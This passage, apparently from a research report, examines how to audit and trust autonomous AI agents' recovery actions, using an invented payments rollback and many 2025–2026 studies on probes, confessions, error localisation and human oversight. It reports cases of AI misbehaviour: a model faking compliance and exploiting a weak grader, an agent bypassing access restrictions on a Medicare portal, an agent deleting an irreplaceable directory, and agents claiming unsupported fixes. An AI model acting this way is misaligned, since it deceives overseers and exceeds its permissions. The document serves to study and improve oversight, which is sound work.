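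False alarms would be more common in ordinary use. The report was unfaithful in 31% of the Qwen3-8B runs. The probe found 83% of these unfaithful reports, and 78% of its alarms were correct, so it wrongly flagged about one faithful report in ten. At the same rates, if only 50 of 1,000 recovery reports were unfaithful, the probe would flag about 42 of them and about 100 faithful ones.

The probe may also need retraining for each kind of work. When the researchers left web research out of the training data for the Qwen3-8B probe, it did no better than chance on those tasks, with an AUC of 0.498. Adding a few labelled examples raised the AUC to 0.842. None of the tasks involved repairing a running service, so a payments operator would have to collect examples from its own incidents.

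Individual cases show why the risk score can't be treated as conclusive. One agent had to find an answer in a presentation that contained only random text. It answered "Philosopher's Stone" without mentioning the problem, and the probe's risk score was below 0.001. In another run, the corrections led the agent to admit honestly that it had found no document and saved no summary, yet the score was still 0.77.

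### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to report their own failures. After its main answer, the model writes a report that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score has no effect on the reward for the main answer. Admitting to cheating therefore doesn't lower the model's reward for the task, and it raises the score for the confession. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence to make the letter look compliant, but admitted in its confession that the sentences didn't have the required lengths.

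OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess in 4.4% of all responses, including those with no violation. If it had broken an instruction in half of its responses, 8.8% of the violations would have gone unconfessed.

In another experiment, the model learned to exploit a weak grader in its main answers, and their true accuracy fell as training continued. Its confessions, however, became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all the violations. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that will convince a grader. The company calls the work a proof of concept, carried out with relatively little computing power and data.

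When confessions missed a violation, it was almost always because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This limits how much a confession can add to a recovery log. If the payments agent had instructions to rule out a database fault, it could confess that it hadn't done so. But if it wrongly believed that version 41 had a bug, an honest confession would repeat the mistake. The agent could also be mistaken about why it chose a rollback. OpenAI's method rewards an accurate account of whether the model followed its instructions, which is easier to check than an account of what caused its decision.

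### When a reason given afterwards is enough

Some readers will object that a log doesn't need to record the real cause of a decision. An engineer may roll back a release out of habit and work out the next morning why it was a good decision. If the release was recent, the rollback was easy to reverse and enough payments were at risk, those facts justify the rollback, in Miller's sense, whatever the engineer was thinking at the time.

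The objection is correct for some uses of the log:

| Use | Is a valid reason given afterwards enough? |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to leave the rollback in place | Yes, because this depends on the service and the risks |
| Checking that the agent had permission | Yes, because the policy and the facts settle it |
| Handing the incident to another engineer | Yes, if the reason comes with its evidence and the remaining unknowns |
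| Predicting what the agent will do next time | Only if tests show that its explanations predict its behaviour |
| Correcting the agent's instructions | No, because the correction might target the wrong factor |
| Giving the agent more authority | No, because it may have been right by luck |

Even for the first three uses, somebody has to check the argument independently, because a language model can justify bad decisions as readily as good ones. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) asked three older models to explain the actions of a program that managed electricity generation. For each model, they selected 20 cases in which the program chose an option that pointed in the wrong direction even though a better one was available. The models defended the choice in 80–95% of these cases.

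The researchers encouraged this by asking in the prompt why the program had acted and implying that it was right. They didn't test a neutral question, but log software often uses the same kind of leading question. Suppose a model justifies every good action and 90% of bad ones, and half of all actions are good. Seeing a justification should then raise a reader's estimate of the chance that the action was good only from 50% to 53%. The reader learns much more by checking whether the stated facts are true and were available to the agent at 02:19.

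Prediction falls between the two groups because an explanation can be useful without being fully causal. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) measures usefulness by how well human readers and model judges predict a model's behaviour, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive. Persuasiveness is a poor substitute for such a test. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites earlier research in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped them predict the model's behaviour.

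The distinction matters most when someone tries to fix the agent. In the invented reruns, an operator who trusted the log might tell the agent to compare release times with error times more carefully. The agent would probably keep rolling back, because the release time had no clear effect on its decision. Moving rollback down the list of remedies would change its behaviour, but nothing in the agent's explanation would lead the operator to try that.

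## Using the log to find faults and judge interventions

An accurate log helps only once someone reads it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines bypassed access restrictions on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026 and opened non-public files. OpenAI learned of the access in August, but Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, didn't hear about it until 10 September. Even a complete trace of the agent's actions would not have helped the agency during those 12 weeks.

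An audit makes such reading routine. It has five steps:

1. Choose which entries to examine.
2. Rebuild the timeline from the trace and from other systems' records.
3. Find the first decisive error, if there was one.
4. Judge whether the intervention was needed, unnecessary or harmful.
5. Use the findings to change the agent's permissions or tests.

### Choosing the entries

Suppose the payments agent carries out 10,000 recoveries a year and 1% of them do more harm than good. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains no harmful recovery is about

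0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049,

or 5%. On average, such a sample contains only three harmful recoveries, which is too few to reveal a pattern. If the true rate were 0.1%, the sample would contain none 74% of the time. A clean sample of 300 is therefore good evidence that fewer than 1% of recoveries are harmful, but not that none are. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful recovery. If the auditor misses one in five, the chance of a clean result rises from 5% to 9%.

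Auditors can find more of the harm by examining riskier entries more often. Warning signs in the log include irreversible commands, failed verification, entries that are still open, and a refused command followed by another route to the same result. In this invented example, high-risk recoveries make up 5% of the total but cause most of the harm:

| | High-risk | Low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries in the year | 500 | 9,500 |
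| Harmful recoveries | 60 | 40 |
| Entries audited | 200 | 100 |
| Harmful recoveries expected in the sample | 24 | 0.4 |

The sample now contains about 24 harmful recoveries instead of three. But 24 out of 300 is 8%, far above the true rate of 1%. To correct for this, the auditor counts each audited high-risk entry as 500/200 = 2.5 recoveries and each low-risk entry as 9,500/100 = 95. On average, this gives the right total of 100. A single audit's estimate can still be far from 100, because about two samples in three will contain no harmful low-risk recoveries, and each one found adds 95 to the estimate.

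Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, combine this kind of weighting with a model's prediction for every entry. They estimate success rates, but the same formula works for harm:

rate = (1/*n*) Σ [*m*ᵢ + (*R*ᵢ/φᵢ)(*Y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)].

Here *m*ᵢ is the predicted chance that recovery *i* was harmful, and φᵢ is the chance that auditors select it. *R*ᵢ is 1 if they selected it and 0 if not, and *Y*ᵢ is their verdict. On average the formula gives the true rate even if the model's predictions are wrong, as long as selection is random and every entry has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If auditors never look at routine retries, no formula can estimate the harm those retries cause.

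In a simulated test by Ameur and colleagues, human audits of a random 12% of runs kept the average error to about 2 percentage points, while correcting an automatic judge's verdicts with 600 separately labelled runs left an average of 18.8 points. They also cite an analysis in which three language-model judges recognised 84–88% of the successes among the shortest traces but only 18–48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, but an operator shouldn't assume that a judge tested on quick retries will work on long, complicated recoveries.

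Automatic screening can still be used to choose what people read first. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) puts the cost of auditing one action with a model at about $0.0028, so screening all 10,000 recoveries would cost about $28. It suggests checking actions with outside effects as they happen and sampling the rest. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) recommends using monitors to rank runs for human review, not to replace it, because most alarms are false when failures are rare.

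Some auditors review all the riskiest cases. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) describes a review of 300 coding runs that included all 117 rated high-risk, with the medium-risk runs chosen partly for signs of loss. This works well for finding problems, but auditors can estimate the overall rate of problems only if they know each run's chance of selection.

The sample should include recoveries that apparently succeeded. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. The benchmark scored the run as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions across 2,518 runs. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and a simple search for dangerous commands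 missed 77% of them.

### Rebuilding the timeline

The auditor combines the agent's trace with records from systems that the agent didn't consult. For the payments incident, the combined timeline is:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 02:06 | Version 41 goes live | Deployment history |
| 02:14 | Error rate reaches 6% | Service metrics |
| 02:19:04 | Rollback starts | Agent's trace |
| 02:19:46 | First copy of the service runs version 40 | Agent's trace |
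| 02:20:28 | Second copy runs version 40 | Agent's trace |
| 02:22 | Another process raises the connection limit | Database change history |
| 02:27:02 | Agent reads an error rate of 0.3% | Agent's trace |

The agent took no reading between 02:19 and 02:27, so the errors could have stopped at any time in that gap. The auditor also has to check that the clocks agree. If the database's clock was two minutes fast, its limit really changed at 02:20, before the rollback finished. Comparing the times both systems recorded for the same event, such as a connection from the payments service, would show any difference between the clocks.

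The timeline should include what the agent received as well as what it wrote. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to locate the decisive step in 220 failed runs. With the full trace, the best method that didn't rerun anything was right 30% of the time, compared with 17% when it saw only the agents' outputs. Rerunning parts of the task raised the figure to 33%.

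Transcripts are weaker evidence of motive, because a motive inferred from an agent's messages and reasoning is an interpretation. This applies to the August report by the evaluation group METR, which reviewed such text from the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face to explain why the agents had acted.

### Finding the first decisive error

A problem often becomes visible at a later step than the one that caused it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the task succeed. Its software links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used, then follows those links backward and forward from suspicious steps.

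In one example, agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 19 they gave a final answer of five, but the correct answer was six. Their answer came from a comparison at step 16, which used a table retrieved at step 12. The table correctly placed *Demon Slayer* tenth, but the comparison left it out and included *Wonder Woman 1984*, which was just outside the top ten. The decisive error was therefore at step 16 rather than in the retrieval.

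In the payments incident, the auditor first has to decide what failed. The service recovered, so the failure is the agent's unsupported claim that the rollback fixed the fault. Under Deng and colleagues' definition, the decisive error could be acting at 02:19 without querying the database, because a query might have revealed a shortage of connections. Chen and colleagues instead look for the point where failure becomes inevitable. The agent could have queried the database at any time before it reported, so under their definition the decisive error is the report.

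Rahman and colleagues judge each step only on the evidence available at the time. By that standard, rolling back a release that had gone live eight minutes before the errors was not a mistake. The auditor should state which definition of a mistake applies, because it affects the remedy. Blaming the 02:19 decision suggests changing how the agent investigates, while blaming the report suggests changing what the agent may claim in it.

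In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up gradually, with no single decisive error. An audit form should therefore allow "no decisive error" as an answer, just as a log entry should allow "no diagnosis recorded" when an agent recovers without visibly recognising the error, as in some ReInBench runs.

### How well models locate errors

Searching long traces by hand is slow, so researchers have tested whether models can do it. Early tests used two collections from 2025. TRAIL contains 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors, according to *CatchBench* (2026), and Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents.

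Early results were poor. On TRAIL, models that read a whole trace at once had a location accuracy of at most 54.6%. On the two parts of Who&When, the reported accuracy in identifying the exact step was 25.5% and 8.8%.

Results on both collections have since improved. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) presents a system that examines each part of a TRAIL trace separately. Its location accuracy was 82.3% on question-answering traces and 86.0% on software traces. Newer models that read the whole trace at once did no better than those from 2025, so the method probably accounts for the improvement. On Who&When, Deng and colleagues' system identified the exact step in 52.7% of runs, compared with 17.9% for the same model prompted directly.

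Deng and colleagues scored higher still, at 80.3%, on 300 traces from a newer collection called Who&When Pro. But these traces may be easier. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only those where the error made the task fail. The same model also scored 69.7% on these traces when asked directly.

Errors that arise naturally in long runs remain hard to locate. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on TRAVERSE, a collection of such runs. The best result for finding the first mistake was 26.8% on software engineering tasks and 32.3% on command-line tasks. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a similar average of 34.11% across its own tests, compared with 25.69% when the same model did not use the paper's method. AI companies have released stronger models since these tests, so current rates may be higher.

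| Collection | Errors | Best exact-step accuracy in these 2026 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Arose during the runs | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text traces | Inserted by researchers | 80.3% |
| TRAVERSE, software engineering | Arose during the runs | 26.8% |
| TRAVERSE, command-line tasks | Arose during the runs | 32.3% |

Even a high score may not mean that a model understood the trace. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step as the error was correct 67–96% of the time on the sets of runs where they tested this. In their own collection, most failures occurred because the agent gave up, and the labelling rule placed the error near the end. When they replayed 596 failures, only 66 had a step that demonstrably put success out of reach, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting by how much a method beats the best fixed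 guess. In TRAVERSE, first mistakes are spread widely through the runs, so a fixed guess would do badly.

For now, a model is more useful for finding where to start reading than for identifying the exact mistake. GPT-5.5 found the exact first mistake in 21.9% of the software runs in TRAVERSE, but came within three steps of it in 48.7%. Human judgments also need a second opinion. Chen and colleagues' annotators reached an agreement score of only 0.64 (1 is perfect) on the decisive step before they discussed their differences.

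### Needed, unnecessary or harmful

Finding an error doesn't show whether the agent should have intervened. An intervention was needed if the fault would otherwise have continued or become worse, unnecessary if the system would have recovered just as well without it, and harmful if it left things worse than doing nothing would have. All three judgments depend on what would have happened without the intervention, which the log can't record.

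In *Sentry* (October 2026), Ji, Lu and colleagues compared software's judgments about interventions with people's. Sentry monitors an agent and asks for a corrected action if the agent tries an invalid one. If the agent is stuck or acting on unsupported claims, Sentry sends it guidance and checks after ten more steps whether it has recovered. Sentry intervenes by sending messages to an agent, not by repairing a running service.

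For the audit, the researchers selected 200 short stretches of trace, 50 from each of four benchmarks. Sentry had intervened in 113 of them, and the other 87 came from moments in the same tasks when it hadn't. Two of the researchers labelled each stretch separately and then settled their disagreements.

The annotators first saw only the events before the possible intervention, and judged whether one was needed without knowing if Sentry had intervened. They then read Sentry's message and the agent's next steps, and judged whether the message was helpful and whether the agent had recovered. They never saw Sentry's assessment of the recovery.

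| Judgment | Cases | Result | Annotator agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was an intervention needed? | 200 | Sentry matched the annotators in 86.0% | 0.89 |
| Did the agent recover? | 99 | Sentry matched the annotators in 81.8% | 0.82 |
| Was the intervention helpful? | 113 | The annotators called 85.8% helpful | 0.82 |

The recovery row leaves out 14 corrections of invalid actions, because the environment had already accepted or rejected them. All three percentages were lowest on software engineering tasks, where Sentry matched the annotators on recovery in 76.9% of cases. More than half of the sample contained an intervention, so the 86.0% figure may not hold in ordinary use, where most moments need none. The annotators worked on the project, and an outside team might have been stricter.

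An auditor of recovery actions could use the same two-stage procedure, because knowing that the error rate fell to 0.3% makes it harder to judge fairly whether the 02:19 rollback was a sensible decision.

The researchers also tested directly what would have happened without Sentry's guidance. They copied the agent's state at 200 points where Sentry had sent guidance, then continued one copy with the guidance and one without. These are the numbers of pairs in each combination, judged by Sentry's own recovery check:

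| | Recovered without guidance | Did not recover without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with guidance | 55 | 66 |
| Did not recover with guidance | 12 | 67 |

The guidance apparently enabled recovery in 66 pairs and was unnecessary in 55. It may have prevented recovery in 12, and in 67 the agent stayed stuck with or without it. The agent's choices vary at random, so a single pair can't show how the guidance affected that case, but the totals give a fair estimate of its overall effect.

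The copy with guidance had a better final score in 74 pairs (37%), the same score in 101 and a worse one in 25, although the annotators had called 85.8% of interventions in the other sample helpful. A message can address the right problem and still leave the outcome unchanged, so an auditor who reads only the justification is likely to overestimate how much an intervention helped.

Unnecessary interventions can also do harm. When the researchers made Sentry send guidance at every scheduled check, the agent's average reward on a shopping benchmark fell from 0.468 to 0.136, below the 0.170 it earned with no help.

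### The verdict on the payments rollback

An operator can't return the live payments service to its state at 02:19 and try again without the rollback, but the auditor can say what evidence would show whether the cause was a fault in version 41 or the old database connection limit.

Some of that evidence may already exist. From 02:19:46 to 02:20:28, one copy of the service ran version 40 while the other still ran version 41. If payments failed only on the copy running version 41, the release was probably involved, but if they failed equally on both, the shared database is the more likely cause. Detailed readings would also show whether the errors stopped before 02:22, and the database's own log would show whether it had refused connections.

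The best test is to run both versions under both connection limits in a test environment, with the same traffic as at 02:14:

| Test | If version 41 has an unrelated bug | If connections ran out regardless of version | If version 41 opens too many connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 41, old limit | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Version 41, new limit | Fails | Works | Works |
| Version 40, old limit | Works | Fails | Works |
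| Version 40, new limit | Works | Works | Works |

The second and third tests are enough to distinguish the explanations. Running version 41 under the new limit would reveal an unrelated bug, but if that version worked, the auditor would still need to try version 40 under the old limit. The traffic matters because a test system with little traffic may never run short of connections.

Whether the rollback was justified depends on the result. If version 41 had a bug unrelated to connections, the rollback was needed, because 12 payments a minute would have kept failing until an engineer arrived. If connections ran out regardless of version, the rollback was unnecessary, and harmful if it interrupted any payments. If version 41 opened too many connections, the rollback ended the errors about 90 seconds sooner than the new limit would have. That would have prevented about 18 payment failures,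 minus any payments the rollback interrupted.

Until someone runs the tests, the auditor's finding could read:

> The agent had permission to roll back, and the decision was reasonable on the evidence it had at 02:19. The service recovered, but the cause is undetermined, so the rollback may not have helped. The agent's claim that the rollback fixed the fault is unsupported, and it should have checked the database before making that claim. The next steps are to compare errors on the two copies between 02:19:46 and 02:20:28, then test version 41 under the new limit and version 40 under the old one.

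### Faults that keep returning

An agent can recover successfully every time while the underlying fault gets worse. Suppose a reporting service slowly fills its memory and the agent restarts it whenever it stops responding. These are invented figures for four weeks:

| Week | Restarts | Successful | Average time between restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 56 hours |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 34 hours |
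| 3 | 8 | 8 | 21 hours |
| 4 | 14 | 14 | 12 hours |

The agent has succeeded in all 30 recoveries, and an auditor who read any one entry would find nothing wrong. Before the agent took over, an engineer woken 14 times in a week would have looked for the cause. Now no one is woken, so the leak may go unnoticed until the service fails faster than the agent can restart it.

The useful measures are recoveries per fault, time between recoveries, total downtime, and the share of recoveries followed by the same symptom within, say, a week. The auditor should group entries by component and symptom rather than by the agent's diagnosis, since the agent might attribute the same symptom to memory one night and a slow network the next. Calculating these measures requires every entry. If 10,000 recoveries included 30 restarts, a random sample of 300 would contain, on average, fewer than one of them.

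Ji and colleagues' results show how a total count of interventions can hide repetition within tasks. Sentry intervened 227 times across 93 shopping tasks, about 2.4 times per task. On software engineering it intervened only 90 times, but all in nine tasks, an average of ten each. Five of the nine tasks eventually succeeded, and an auditor would want to know why they required so many interventions.

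An operator can set a limit, such as three recoveries from the same symptom in a week. After that, the agent could still restart the service, but the software would open a ticket for a person to find the cause. The ticket should stay open until the symptom stops returning, even if every restart succeeds.

### Changing permissions and tests

The payments finding doesn't justify taking away the agent's permission to roll back, because the action was easy to reverse and, on the earlier estimate, needed only a 20% chance of success to be worthwhile. A better change would be to make the agent look for the obvious alternatives before it names a cause.

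*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) builds a similar rule into a diagnostic assistant. The software rejects a final report that lacks the minimum evidence for that type of alert, lists what is missing and lets the model continue investigating. If a program keeps crashing, for instance, the assistant must have read both the program's state and its logs. The payments operator could require the number of open database connections and a list of recent changes before the agent may write that a release caused an error. Such a rule ensures that the agent looked at the evidence, but the agent may still misinterpret it.

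To test the interpretation, a developer could restore the agent's context from 02:14 and supply a database reading that shows no free connections. The agent passes if it reads that figure and doesn't blame version 41 without further evidence. A second test should supply a healthy database and an error message that clearly comes from version 41, so that the agent doesn't just learn to blame the database. Like the rerun test, each of these tests needs many runs.

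Audit findings can also improve an agent's instructions. When Deng and colleagues passed their diagnoses to a program that writes reusable instructions for agents, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the program's usual method. But keeping every lesson in the agent's context permanently can make it perform worse. When Ji and colleagues gave an agent recovery advice only when it met a matching problem, it earned an average reward of 0.364 on the shopping benchmark. When they also kept all the advice in its context the whole time, the reward fell to 0.296. The payments operator should therefore show the agent "check the database connections" only when payments start failing.

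The operator also has to correct the agent's memory of past incidents. The entry for the 02:19 rollback should read "service recovered, cause unconfirmed" until the tests of the two versions are complete.

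## Whether explanations help people trust the right actions

The engineer who reads the payments entry in the morning has to decide whether to leave version 40 running and whether the agent may roll back on its own again. An explanation is useful if it improves these decisions. Calibrated trust means accepting good interventions and rejecting bad ones. When the agent has already acted, the engineer accepts the change by leaving it in place, or rejects it by reversing it or asking a person to take over.

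### Why higher acceptance isn't enough

Suppose an agent proposes 100 recoveries, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad. Without explanations, engineers accept 65% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Discrimination is the difference between the two rates:

*D* = P(accept | good) − P(accept | bad).

Here *D* is 45 percentage points. The table compares two invented explanation styles. Style A raises acceptance of both good and bad actions by 15 points, while style B raises acceptance of good actions and lowers acceptance of bad ones. The last row assumes that accepting a bad action does five times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

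| | No explanation | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good actions accepted | 52 of 80 (65%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Bad actions accepted | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| All actions accepted | 56 | 71 | 66 |
| Discrimination | 45 points | 45 points | 70 points |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 77 | 82 |
| Cost of mistakes | 48 | 51 | 26 |

Style A produces the highest acceptance but doesn't help engineers tell good actions from bad. Because most of the actions are good, engineers who accept more of everything make more correct decisions, but their mistakes also do more harm. A study therefore has to include bad actions and report the acceptance rates for good and bad actions separately. Trust ratings alone are even less informative, whether they come from people or from simulated overseers like those in *HCI-EDM*.

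### A clearer trace and more confident mistakes

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured how well people judge an agent's work from its trace. They ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent used a web browser to carry out tasks and answer questions, which is a different kind of work from recovery.

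In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a cited text linked statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Each method was tested on different tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

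In the third study, a controlled comparison, each participant judged four answers using the ordinary trace and four using a new interface that linked requirements and assumptions to the trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from the paper's reported averages.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
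| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| All judgments that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer, from 1 to 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy improved only because participants accepted two more correct answers. They did not catch more errors with the new interface, although they took about 230 seconds to identify one instead of 271.

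The confidence ratings changed more. With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer, so a manager could have used low confidence as a reason to recheck the answer. With the new interface, their confidence was about the same whether they were right or wrong.

These results are imprecise because the study had only 12 participants. The effect on accuracy was 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94), and the effect on confidence in wrongly accepted answers was 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88). The researchers prepared the requirements and links by hand, and an automatic version could be less accurate. If the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the interface displayed that claim with a green tick. A payments log that puts a tick beside "cause found" could mislead an engineer in the same way.

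### How much of the record people read

Participants in a controlled study read the trace because a researcher has asked them to. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers use a coding agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. All four concentrated while studying the request and planning the work. Once the agent was running, two looked away from the screen, and a third made the remark that became the paper's title. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first one did.

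One of the four participants noticed that the output was wrong and gave the agent clearer instructions until it was right. The others saw a correct result and stopped. This was a single task with very few people, but it suggests a problem for recovery logs, because nothing prompts an engineer to look at how the agent made a repair that appears to work.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the same company. Most of the developers rarely watched their agents work. They checked afterwards, often by "eyeballing" the output and the agent's summary. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and some trusted the agent more when they didn't know the subject themselves.

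Several of the developers interviewed also treated the agent's plan as an account of what it had done. This is least reliable during a recovery, when agents often depart from their plans. The developers mostly delegated small tasks, for which a quick look may be enough, and interviews can't show how many mistakes they missed.

A larger survey suggests that people also approve actions with little scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports usable answers from 203 developers who work with coding agents. 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

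Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The answers are self-reported and concern coding in general, but they suggest that a warning at the top of a log entry won't be enough to make people check it.

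### Studies closer to recovery

Senja and colleagues evaluated ARGUS, the diagnostic assistant that must gather a minimum of evidence before it reports, by injecting ten faults into a test system. They interviewed six on-call engineers at one company, who deal with real incidents, about a selection of the resulting reports. ARGUS could read the system but not change it, so the engineers were judging proposed repairs.

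All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but questioned the recommended fixes. Their attitudes roughly matched the quality of the reports. Two raters, with an on-call engineer settling disagreements, judged the diagnosis fully correct in eight cases and partly correct in two. They judged the fixes specific enough to carry out in seven cases, partly so in one and not at all in two. One bad fix contained a command for a software registry that didn't hold the affected program.

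This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the engineers would trust the right fixes, because they described their attitudes instead of accepting or rejecting each one. If they distrusted all ten equally, they would delay seven usable repairs along with the three weak ones. One engineer said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it," but even without the fixes, full trust would be too much. In a real incident, ARGUS correctly reported that the system couldn't fetch a program, but not that an automatic clean-up policy had deleted it. ARGUS had no access to the cloud provider's records, and its report didn't make that gap clear.

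*A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations of software that changes its own behaviour while running. In the study, 54 software engineers from universities and industry used XRL-DINE, a tool that explains why a learning system made particular decisions at important moments. The study assessed how well the engineers performed tasks with the tool, and how useful and easy to use they found it. This kind of adaptation is close to autonomous recovery, but an engineer could do well on these tasks and still approve a bad adaptation.

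Explaining a failure doesn't always help people correct it. *ACTER* (2024) showed people car crashes in a simulated driving task and explained how a different sequence of actions could have changed the outcome. Non-experts became no better at diagnosing or correcting the failures. Like readers of the payments log, the participants had to follow long chains of events, but an on-call engineer would have more expertise.

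Designers cannot choose an explanation format just by asking readers which one they like. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), participants rated explanations in ordinary language as more useful but performed better with explanations based on decision trees. Readers may therefore rate a fluent paragraph above a table of evidence that would have led them to better decisions.

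### Trust in an automatic rescue

The US Air Force's F-16 fighter provides field evidence on recovery actions taken without the pilot's approval. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service since 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness during a hard turn and couldn't have used an explanation at that moment.

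In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) examined what made test pilots accept the system. Pilots cared that it didn't interrupt normal flying and that its manoeuvre resembled the one they would have chosen. Training also mattered because it let them see for themselves that the system was reliable.

Ho and colleagues (2017) then interviewed operational pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. The pilots generally trusted the system but remained somewhat sceptical, and its record of saving lives strengthened their trust. The interviews also raised a concern that a display cue warning of an approaching manoeuvre could change how pilots flew.

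The pilots' experience gave them evidence that a description of the algorithm couldn't, because a pilot can understand exactly how the system predicts a crash without knowing whether it will work over real mountains. Each save was evidence that the system acted when needed, and each uneventful low flight was evidence that it didn't intervene unnecessarily, both of which matter for calibrated trust. However, neither study compared pilots who had received explanations with pilots who hadn't, so explanations may also have helped.

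The ARGUS engineers also wanted to see a series of correct reports before giving the assistant more authority, beginning with a short list of approved commands. None of them proposed full autonomy.

A software agent's record is harder to interpret than the F-16 system's. The F-16 system performs one kind of manoeuvre against one kind of danger, and it is usually obvious when it has saved the aircraft. The payments agent's repairs vary, and a recovery doesn't prove that the repair was needed, so its record should also count unnecessary and harmful interventions. The count should restart whenever the operator changes the model.

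### Do explanations cause over-reliance?

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Two experiments from 2021 shaped the debate about whether explanations increase it. Both used AI systems that advised people on single decisions, so they are also indirect evidence about explanation logs for autonomous recovery actions.

Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people classify reviews as positive or negative and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct, as style A does in the invented example.

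*To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca and colleagues, tested cognitive forcing, which means designs that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. In an experiment, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for its advice, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations but didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than they helped others.

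The newer evidence doesn't support a general rule that explanations cause over-reliance. In the controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people accepted 11 wrong answers with each display, although the more explanatory one made them more confident. Both displays included the trace, so we can't tell from this study what would have happened with no explanation. The results with the three summaries suggest that content matters. Readers may stop checking when they see a flowchart of sensible steps, while a list of assumptions shows them something that could be wrong.

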